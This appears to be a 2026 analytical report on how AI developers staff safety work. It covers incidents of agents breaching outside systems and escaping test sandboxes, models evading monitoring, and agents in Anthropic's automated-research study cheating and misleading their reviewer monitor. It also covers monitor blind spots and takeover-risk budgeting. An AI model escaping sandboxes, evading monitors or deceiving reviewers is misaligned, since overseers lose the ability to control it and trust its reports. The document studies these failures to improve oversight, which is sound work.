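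OpenAI told the agency about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, revealed the breach on 24 September, so if OpenAI had told the agency by then, the breach happened no later than 2 July. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident prompted its wider review of what its agents had done, and it did not link its agents to that incident until 20 July. If that review uncovered the Medicare breach, OpenAI knew about it for at most 66 days before telling the agency. The delay could have been much shorter, since staff may have found the breach only in September.

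Other cases have clearer dates:

| Case | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | Between 23 and 30 July | The public on 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | The public in September |
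| Medicare portal | By 2 July, if the 84 days run from the breach | Not public | The agency after 84 days |

In the cases with known dates, finding the incident took much longer than announcing it, so an extra person would probably shorten the total delay more by searching old records than by preparing notices. The Medicare case may be an exception, but nobody can tell until OpenAI publishes the date it found out.

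Quick disclosure can make reports less complete and less accurate. Anthropic published its first three cases within a week of starting its review, but missed a fourth in its hurried search. It also described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. After a slower analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

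That correction affects staffing as well as Anthropic's reputation, because a company that classifies an incident too early may assign only security engineers to it when alignment researchers are needed too.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

On 26 September Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. In some, models bypassed restrictions, left their test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. The total includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave, and most episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. Mills' sources expected the total to grow, and she did not give separate totals for the companies.

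The number is also less surprising given how many tests the companies run. In an experiment where Claude Opus 5.5 could not solve the task otherwise, it tried to leave its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The important number for staffing is how many episodes a person needs to look at, and neither company has published it.

OpenAI told ITPro that its review prioritizes incidents by the type and severity of their effect on outside parties (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). The company is also examining less serious abuse, such as agents leaving spam-like messages for one another on other people's websites. Altman later said that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

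Putting outside victims first is fair, since they may need to protect themselves, but it could give early warnings low priority. The agents' first messages to one another in May were on an internal service and affected nobody outside OpenAI, so they would have ranked near the bottom under this rule, even though they were the best early sign of what happened in July. A better rule might reserve a few investigators for harmless episodes of an unfamiliar kind, even while victims are waiting.

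Anthropic has published more about the size of its search. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. After finding the case that this scan had missed, the company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent.
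2. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts.
3. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious or worse.

Anthropic had to rely on AI for the second step, the sorting, because people could not have done it. At one minute per transcript, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 87 years, working 44 forty-hour weeks a year. A minute would also be far too short for the worst cases, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic still has reason to be careful about relying on AI, because one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident by accepting the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

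The search found all four known cases again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number to test it on, and the company already knew what those cases looked like. An incident of a different kind, or one that left no obvious trace of internet access, could still be in the other 98 percent.

### What the companies gave up

Most of the sacrifices the companies describe involve products, research and training time. A company would want to publicise such sacrifices because they make it look careful. The evidence that commercial work gave way to safety is still fairly good, particularly for Anthropic, which says how many engineers it reassigned and describes the conditions for their return.

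Some safety work stopped too, including Anthropic's outside hacking tests and the evaluations OpenAI paused in September. Some of the last training environments Anthropic restarted needed manual review. Stopping an environment takes little staff time, but restarting it may take a lot, so a pause can leave the same reviewers with a backlog.

It is harder to establish whether other risks lost attention. The companies' accounts of these months contain very little about biological misuse, which could mean that the work continued normally or that the companies did not think to mention it. OpenAI was also reorganising its Preparedness work during the response to Hugging Face, and the reorganisation must have taken some of its managers' time.

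Outside testers took on part of the load as well. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to do the following:

- check that the test environment is sealed before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment
- confirm that each task has a solution
- monitor every run continuously

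These are reasonable requests after four incidents in evaluations built by one partner. But if the checks took two days of a five-day testing period, evaluators would have only three days left to test the model. Anthropic could offset this by giving them longer access.

Nobody knows how the summer would have gone with different priorities. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident closely and improving its monitoring, so this incident is an easy test, and the next one may look different.

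Anthropic has some better evidence from an experiment on its training environments. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated hacking tests, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked its developer's systems and those of other companies. The same model did not misbehave as much before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

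The experiment supports the decision to freeze and repair the environments in April, since it indicates that flawed environments can cause the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents. It can't show how much risk the month-long freeze removed, because Anthropic trained the model on a concentrated set of flawed environments and used another AI model to simulate the systems the trained model attacked. No similar experiment has tested the larger transfer of 150 engineers, so its benefit is still a matter of judgement.

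## Experiments on using AI to extend safety staff

AI already does some of the work of safety staff, such as the first sorting of millions of transcripts in Anthropic's search for past incidents. How much this eases the shortage of specialists depends on how good the AI's work is and how long people need to check it. Several studies from 2026 measured either quality or checking time, but none seems to have measured both for a safety team.

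### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude did alignment research with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents retrain small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour:

| Alignment failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user disagrees |
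| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is reading |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something false under pressure, though it knows better |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their demographic group |
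| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Games the measure of success instead of doing the task |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results. They could choose almost any training method, but could not train on the test questions or copy a stronger model's behaviour. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code for each method before the agent could run it.

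Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed, so raising a model from 60 to 80 percent scored 50 percent. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when the scores are uneven. Scores of 80 and 20 percent on two benchmarks give 40 percent, while 80 and 0 give zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

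Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

These results depended on people choosing the benchmarks well. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on only one prompt injection benchmark, the best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but 2 percent on a second, and it widened the gap on a third by 12 percent. The researchers inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand before accepting any benchmark. Someone with the right skills would have to repeat that work for each new failure.

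A smaller test was closer to what a developer would want. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

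Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human volunteers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and because the scores are noisy, the best one is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The volunteers also may not have been the strongest researchers in the field, since those at leading developers may have more time and better incentives.

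The scoring was also strict for a first attempt, because an idea had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. In three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero, so the agents had only a low score to beat.

For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85 percent of the gap, while six people's ideas closed an average of 20 percent. Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human idea.

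Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. One human idea took eight hours and cost $1,200 at the researchers' pay of $150 an hour. These figures exclude the chips used for training and the staff who built the tests. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests that experienced researchers could spend their time on something else when a problem already has good tests.

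### What the scores leave out

Anthropic's blog first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is a fair correction because automated researchers need a benchmark score to improve, and new or rare failures have no benchmark. The agents that exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face showed a failure of this kind, so automated researchers would have been of little use to the staff who had to understand it in July.

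Benchmarks and simulated conversations also only approximate how a model behaves in real use. In its assessment of its own hacking incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their improvements would last through long further training on other tasks.

The check for damage to general ability was also weak. It would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 points. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A developer would need to test any of these methods further before using it in a product.

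A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor was also an AI and a more determined cheat might hide its reasoning.

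### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies have had longer to see what happens to human checking when AI produces more work. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

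| Measure | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19 percent | 84 percent |

The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment.

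The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and the share they accepted stayed roughly flat. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss slow damage and rare serious defects. The study also can't establish exactly how much of the extra output AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. A cautious estimate is that AI raised output by about 46 percent and company-wide changes account for the rest of the doubling.

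AI developers' own code may have a similar problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no detected AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, though this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. For the accounts that submitted the most changes, the review rate was below 30 percent.

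Less thorough review should worry a safety team more than a software company. When a software feature breaks, customers complain and engineers can reverse the change. If a reviewer wrongly accepts an analysis that a model is safe, people may not notice the mistake until the model does something dangerous.

### How checking time limits the gain

Suppose a specialist needs 10 hours to analyse an incident alone. An AI system can draft the analysis five times faster, in 2 hours, but the specialist must spend 5 hours checking it. In a 40-hour week, one specialist could then handle the following:

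| Arrangement | Specialist's hours per analysis | Analyses per week |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 4 |
| AI drafts alone and the specialist checks | 5 | 8 |
| The specialist also supervises the drafting | 7 | 5.7 |
| AI drafts alone, but the specialist must redo a quarter of the analyses | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The same staff can handle at most twice as many incidents, even if the AI drafts instantly. To handle three times as many, the specialist would have to check each draft in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the specialist has to redo half the drafts from scratch, the AI saves no time.

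At this point, drafts that are easier to check would help a developer more than a faster model would. Chen and colleagues had their agents explain each method in a short paper before seeing its results, so that people could follow the idea and the agents couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

A busy team could also spend less time on each check. Cutting each check from 5 hours to 2 would let the specialist approve 20 analyses a week, which would look like a great success if only completed analyses were counted. The software company's reviewers seem to have done something similar.

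### Error rates in sorting alerts and reports

Sorting is a more obvious use of AI during an emergency, because it reduces the number of cases people have to read. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model on security alerts. The model closed about 90 percent of the false alarms, cutting them from 33 a day to about 3, but it also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that contained evidence of an attack. Of 39 attacks the system had detected, 12 to 17 disappeared entirely from the list human analysts would see.

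An earlier test had seemingly better results, but when nearly all alerts are harmless, a model can miss real attacks and still have high overall accuracy. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 98 percent of alerts correctly in one dataset and 97 percent in another. The second dataset contained only five real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them.

AI also misjudges severity, which staff need to know to set priorities. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on rating the severity of 240 reports of software flaws. With the best instructions, a model chose the right level 49.6 percent of the time, only about 10 percentage points better than calling every flaw "medium". When the models were wrong, they usually rated flaws too severe, partly because they treated harm that a report said could happen as harm that had happened. If a model rates most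 reports as severe, its ratings don't help staff decide which to read first. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o, so current ones may do better.

The most encouraging result concerns transcripts of AI agents, which safety staff also have to read. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the errors agents had made on reasoning tasks and agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 87 percent of the time. It was therefore about as good as a second person at applying a fixed list of known errors, but this doesn't show that it would notice a new kind of error.

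These results suggest using AI to rank cases rather than close them. Companies were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September. If AI ranked a serious case too low, staff would get to it late, but if AI closed it by mistake, they might never see it. Ranking has less of an advantage if staff never reach the bottom of the list.

AI also creates more reports for staff to check. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl stopped offering rewards for reported flaws after AI-written submissions pushed the share of genuine reports below 5 percent. At that rate, staff read more than 20 reports on average to find one real flaw, and a well-written false report takes longer to reject than an obviously careless one.

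### When the helper shares the subject's faults

An AI helper may miss a fault in another model because it has the same fault. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could make a dangerous model look safe even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Agents often share weights, training methods and data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also removes only the mistakes that people notice.

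Suppose two readers each miss 10 of 100 dangerous transcripts. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 transcript gets past both on average. If they have the same blind spots, all 10 get past both, and the second reader catches nothing new and only creates false confidence. A shared blind spot could be why one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

One reply is to settle questions with a test rather than the helper's opinion. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, agreed that a piece of security software had a flaw. A single practical test proved that the flaw did not exist. Chen and colleagues similarly relied on benchmarks they had chosen in advance. This is a good reply when a decisive test exists, but many alignment questions have none. Even in Chen and colleagues' experiment, a Claude model judged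 the simulated conversations.

A developer can also use a helper from another company. The small models in the main experiment came from other developers, so they were less likely to share Claude's faults. But in the more realistic test, one Claude model was improving another. Models from different companies are still trained on much of the same text, and a developer may not want to show its most sensitive transcripts to a competitor's system.

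Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers share biases too, but expect AI mistakes to be harder to find because they may not resemble human ones and because agents produce much more work. They discuss two ways to train better AI helpers. One is to train agents on tasks that are easy to check and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, though nobody can directly confirm that it has. The other is to split hard tasks into pieces that people can check, but there is still no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same error.

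When AI sorts cases, people can at least check a random sample of the ones it closes. If they reread 300 and find no serious case, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the closed cases are serious. But if the AI closed 9,000 cases, almost 90 of them could still be serious. Rereading the sample at 15 minutes per case would take 75 hours, or nearly two weeks of one specialist's time, and the specialist would have to recognise any serious case that the AI had missed.

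## Rules for dividing a safety budget, and what models say about them

Even if AI tools free some of the specialists' time, a manager still has to decide which risk gets it. Economists' standard rule is to keep moving people until one more person would reduce risk by the same amount wherever they worked. If another person would remove 3 units of risk working on hacking but only 1 unit working on bioweapons, the manager should move someone from bioweapons to hacking, which would reduce total risk by about 2 units. Each further move gains less, because staff do the most useful jobs first.

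This is the equal-margin rule. It is simple to state but hard to apply without good measurements.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 30 safety staff and faces three risks of size 4, 2 and 1. Each person who joins the work on a risk removes about a tenth of whatever is left of it. These numbers are purely illustrative. If r is the original size of a risk, x is the number of staff working on it and k is their effectiveness (0.1 here), then the risk left over is r × exp(−kx). The developer wants to make the total as small as possible:

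R = r₁ exp(−kx₁) + r₂ exp(−kx₂) + r₃ exp(−kx₃), where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 30

1. One more person on a risk removes about k × r exp(−kx), which is k times the amount left.
2. At the best split, this reduction is the same for every risk that has staff. Since k is also the same, every staffed risk must have the same amount left.
3. The first risk starts out twice as large as the second, so it needs enough extra people to halve it. That takes ln 2 ÷ 0.1, or 6.93 people.
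4. The second risk needs 6.93 more people than the third for the same reason. So x₂ = x₃ + 6.93 and x₁ = x₃ + 13.86.
5. The three numbers add up to 30, so 3x₃ + 20.79 = 30, and x₃ is 3.07.

The best split is therefore about 17, 10 and 3.

| How the developer divides 30 staff | Risk left in each area | Total left |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 10 and 3 (best) | 0.73, 0.74 and 0.74 | 2.21 |
| In proportion to size (17.1, 8.6 and 4.3) | 0.72, 0.85 and 0.65 | 2.22 |
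| 10 each | 1.47, 0.74 and 0.37 | 2.58 |
| All on the largest risk | 0.20, 2.00 and 1.00 | 3.20 |

Putting everybody on the largest risk is the worst of these choices. The last few people there have almost nothing left to do, while nobody works on the other two risks. No number of people added to the largest risk could bring the total below 3, a level that 21 well-placed staff would reach. About 25 people divided in the best way would do as well as 30 divided equally.

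A smaller team should concentrate on fewer risks. If it has fewer than about seven people, all of them should work on the largest risk, because even after six people have worked on it, what remains is larger than the second risk. The third risk should get nobody until the team has about 21 people.

This advice is uncomfortable for a team of five or six, because nobody would notice if one of the neglected risks grew. But with six staff, moving one person to the second risk raises the total only from 5.20 to 5.24, and a manager could reasonably accept that increase to have somebody watching that risk.

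### When nobody knows the numbers

If only the sizes of the risks are uncertain, the manager can use the average estimate for each risk. A risk that is equally likely to be 2 or 6 should get the same staff as one that is certainly 4. If the manager has no idea which of the three risks is largest, their averages are the same, so equal groups of staff are best.

An uneven split can leave more risk than an equal one if the manager ranks the risks wrongly. Suppose the team splits into groups of 17, 10 and 3, but the risks it thought were largest and smallest are really the other way round. The total risk left is then 3.88, while equal groups would have left 2.58, or 1.30 less. Equal groups leave 2.58 whatever the order, which is about 0.37 more than the uneven split leaves when the ranking is right.

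Uncertainty about k, the effectiveness of each person, matters at least as much. Staff may be able to do little about a large risk, so ranking risks by severity isn't enough to decide where the next person should go. Suppose each person on the largest risk is only a fifth as effective as before. The first person assigned to it then removes about 0.08 units, compared with 0.2 on the second risk and 0.1 on the third. The largest risk should get no staff until the team has about 11 people, and with 30 staff the best split is roughly 13, 12 and 5.

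If staff are half as effective on all three risks, the best split of 30 people becomes 22, 8 and none, because it takes more of them to bring the largest risk down to the level of the others.

The formula also assumes that every extra person helps a little, which isn't true of some safety work. A sealed test environment with one connection left open may protect nobody, so the last week of work on it could be worth more than all the earlier weeks. A manager would be wrong to move people off the project after a month because they had achieved nothing so far. For jobs like this, it is better to compare whole projects. Some work, such as better monitoring, also reduces several risks at once, and the manager should add up all its benefits before comparing it with other work.

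Despite these problems, a manager can use the rule without drawing any curves. The manager only needs to guess what one more person would achieve in each team, and what would go undone if the last person to join left. Team leaders can make that guess best, but they have a reason to exaggerate.

### Floors on safety spending

One proposal for setting the size of a safety budget before dividing it is a floor, a minimum share of staff, money or compute that a developer reserves for safety work. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as the economist Li Gan reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

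With a floor, or guaranteed minimum, a safety team would no longer have to argue for its whole share every week. A floor is also easy to explain to the public. If every leading developer had the same floor, the careful ones would fall less far behind the others by respecting it.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposes minimum shares of compute instead of money. The government would require companies to use some percentage of their compute to serve outside customers and another percentage for safety research, preferably research that outsiders can see. The rest could go to capability research, which makes models more powerful. The project wants a safety minimum because some research needs a lot of compute, either to run experiments in advance or to monitor models while they work. The customer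 minimum would let companies keep earning money while they slowed down. A customer minimum of 100 percent would amount to a pause, because a company would have to leave idle any compute that its customers didn't use.

In a later proposal from the same group, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would put a cap on the share for capability research. They give an example of how a company might move its compute:

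| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 percent | 19 percent |
| Serving customers | 19 percent | 51 percent |
| Other research, including safety | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Safeguards that screen what models do | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent | 7 percent |

In this example, most of the freed compute goes to customers. Research other than capability research gets 7 of the 45 percentage points, so capping capability research is a weak way to guarantee compute for other research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves) by a year. They think a year's delay would most likely be too little to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

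Institute for Progress researchers would wait for evidence of danger before shifting resources. They propose thresholds for automated AI research, set after careful analysis of which activities could pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and talent from those activities into new applications of AI, or into work that makes automated research safer or society more resilient. The companies' own policies also use threshold triggers, but those require particular safeguards instead of moving resources. The researchers' approach would cost less than a permanent floor if the danger never came, but would leave less time to hire people if it came quickly.

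### Three objections to floors

The easiest way for a company to meet a floor is to rename work it already does. Suppose a developer spends 30 of its 300 units of research money on safety, and a new law requires 100. It relabels 40 units of work on product reliability as safety and adds 30 units of new safety work. It then reports 100 units, but its real safety spending is 60. That is still double the original amount, so relabelling is a reason to expect less from a floor than its headline figure, but not a good reason to reject floors. The phrase "ethical use" makes Bengio's version easier to meet, because it could cover work on bias or privacy that does nothing about hackers or escaping models.

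Audits would limit relabelling. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any rule limiting the resources for AI research needs these audited reports, even if the rule doesn't mention compute, because a company could break it using unmonitored chips.

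Auditors would find some categories much harder to check than others. They can often tell training from serving customers by how the chips behave, but telling safety research from capability research requires someone to understand the experiment. Even Anthropic can only estimate its own split. According to Gan, the company put safety at about 6 percent of its research compute, using best-effort labels for a single week of 2026. A minimum percentage for safety would also need a clearly defined total, which OpenAI's disputed promise of 20 percent lacked.

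Another objection is that spending floors regulate inputs rather than results. One company can spend a third of its budget on safety research that finds nothing, while another achieves more with a tenth. Regulators still use input rules in many fields because they can count inputs. Few people would want a hospital to drop its minimum number of nurses because some nurses are better than others. The objection is strongest for work that varies in quality as much as safety research, where one good idea may achieve more than many mediocre experiments.

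I'd expect the remaining problem to matter most to a team with several incidents at once.

A developer could put its whole third into the largest risk and still obey the law, though in the example above 30 people assigned that way leave more risk than 21 people assigned well. A regulator could set a separate floor for each risk, but it would need the estimates of r and k that developers lack. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, does not address this division and, as Gan points out, sets no amount of compute for safety research.

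### Ceilings on risk

The AI Futures Project has also proposed a monthly risk ceiling, according to Gan. This would limit a company's total risk but let the company decide how to stay under the limit. To do so as cheaply as possible, the company would put each additional person or chip where it removes the most risk for its cost, which is the equal-margin rule again. Relabelling projects would no longer help, because it doesn't make a model safer.

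A low monthly limit can still allow a lot of risk over time. At 1 percent a month, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 18 months is about 17 percent.

The bigger problem with a yearly ceiling on risk is measuring the risk. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris agrees that a ceiling would lead companies to choose efficiently if somebody could enforce it, but he doubts that this will happen. He expects companies to impose something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover a year, and thinks a government that believed such a figure would respond far more drastically than by arguing about the exact limit. So if a company does meet a government ceiling, he expects the risk assessment to be wrong.

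His argument depends on his high estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent a year would find a 1 percent ceiling plausible. But a regulator would still have to work out which estimate is right, and assessors can't check either one against a catastrophe that has never happened. A ceiling seems more practical for narrower failures that companies can count, such as the share of test runs in which a model leaves its sandbox.

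### What a few insiders can do

Safety staff often don't control the budget. Shlegeris has argued that a small number of worried people inside an AI company could prevent much harm by adopting safety measures that require few resources, even if the company cares little about the risk. In an earlier discussion, he imagined ten such people. They can't delay a release or take a third of the compute, so they should choose the measures that remove the most risk for the least inconvenience to their colleagues.

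The reasoning applies the equal-margin rule to a very small budget. Suppose the ten insiders can impose only 10 units of inconvenience before managers lose patience. Monitoring the company's internal AI agents causes 4 units of inconvenience and removes 8 units of risk, ending unnecessary access to model weights causes 5 and removes 5, and delaying every release for a month causes 50 and removes 30. The delay removes the most risk but exceeds their limit, so they should do the first two, which together remove 13. The numbers are invented, and real insiders would be guessing at all of them.

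Shlegeris describes two ways to improve on this. Researchers can invent measures that give more safety for the same cost, or someone can persuade the company to accept a higher cost. He says thinking about costs made his own research more practical, since staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers make unworkable suggestions. He also worries that this focus made him think too much about what people with little influence can do, and too little about how to change a company's behaviour substantially.

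The approach works when the people asking for safety also choose the measures. For example, an employee whom the company badly wants to keep can threaten to resign and name the changes that would do the most good. It works much less well when the company chooses, because a company that wants to calm its critics will pick whatever does so with the least effort. Redwood Research warns that the work could then go into "safety theater". Insiders and campaigners should then ask for measures that outsiders can verify and that a half-hearted company can't easily do badly. This is one reason Shlegeris has favoured control measures, which don't rely on the model's cooperation.

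A good objection to relying on insiders is that useful measures usually create extra work or delays for their colleagues. Somebody has to maintain the monitoring system, and others have to wait for permission to use the model weights. Insiders with so little influence might also lose it in an emergency, when the company most needs their advice. Shlegeris himself has become less enthusiastic about the approach and now puts more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

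### Gan's model of who should pay

Gan's November 2026 paper examines the larger sacrifices. It covers compute instead of staff, and considers where a developer should get more of it for safety research. The developer begins with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. With this split, which Gan calls full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from an AI system that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts.

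The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of it builds up each month that a capable AI system is in use, and the rest comes with each increase in capability, however slowly the developer makes it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger. A regulator tries to minimize the total danger while limiting the services customers lose and delaying no stage of progress by more than 12 months. In the main version, customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over 18 months, or about two months' worth.

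If the compute comes from customers' share, they immediately get less service, but capability research stays on schedule. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when the research finishes. Halving the research share would delay the finish by only 4.1 months, because Gan assumes that the company's total compute doubles every six months and that research speed falls by less than half.

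The extra time lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes people to existing models for longer. Under Gan's main assumptions, the learning matters more, so taking a unit of compute from capability research reduces danger 25 percent more than taking one from customers.

Which source is better value then depends on what happens to the released chips:

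| After capability research finishes | Reduction in danger per unit of lost service if customers pay | If capability research pays | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the released compute at once | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

When the chips are valuable to customers, delaying their release hurts them more. The better source of compute changes when customers' share of compute after the finish is 63.5 percent. It also changes as the regulator asks for more safety, because customers who have already lost a lot of compute suffer more from losing the next unit. Once the permitted loss of service passes about 30 percent, capability research is the better source in both rows.

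Gan applies the model to Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If capability research had more than 64 percent of the compute, it should be the one to give some up. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use of its own models, so the research share could be below 64 percent. The answer also depends heavily on how quickly the benefit to customers of each additional unit of service declines, which is as much a judgment about the value of the service as a fact. I would therefore treat the paper as a clear account of what the decision depends on, not as a demand that capability researchers give up compute.

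### Why early spending does better

The timing result is more useful to a safety team. Gan compares several plans that cost customers the same total amount of service and leave capability research at 50 percent throughout:

| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 percent | 75 percent |
| A constant increase | 14.8 percent | 57.7 percent |
| Two stages | 25.8 percent at first, then 5 percent | 52.1 percent |
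| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5 percent by halfway | 51.0 percent |

Spending early is better partly because knowledge lasts. Something researchers learn in the second month protects people for the next 16 months, while something they learn in the last month protects them only briefly. In the model, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development, so there is time to prepare for most of it.

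Customers also lose much less if they give up a third of the company's compute early rather than a year later. Early on, the company has fewer chips, and each one runs a weaker model.

Gan's main version assumes that learning depends on safety's share of the compute, not on the number of chips, so researchers learn as much from a third of a small cluster as from a third of a huge one. Many safety researchers would dispute this assumption. If researchers learn more from larger experiments, waiting also has an advantage, and the growth in compute may no longer favour early spending. The point that knowledge lasts would still hold.

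Early spending also makes more sense for research than for emergencies. If a researcher finds a better way to monitor agents, it helps everyone who uses it later. Tracing a break-in mostly helps with that break-in, and investigators can't start on the next one before it happens.

### What the 75 and 51 percent mean

Early safety spending lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one version and from 25 to 14 percent in the other. It removes about half of the danger in both, although the drop in percentage points is larger in the first. Gan adds up the danger over time in a quantity H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Early spending reduces H from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first version and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

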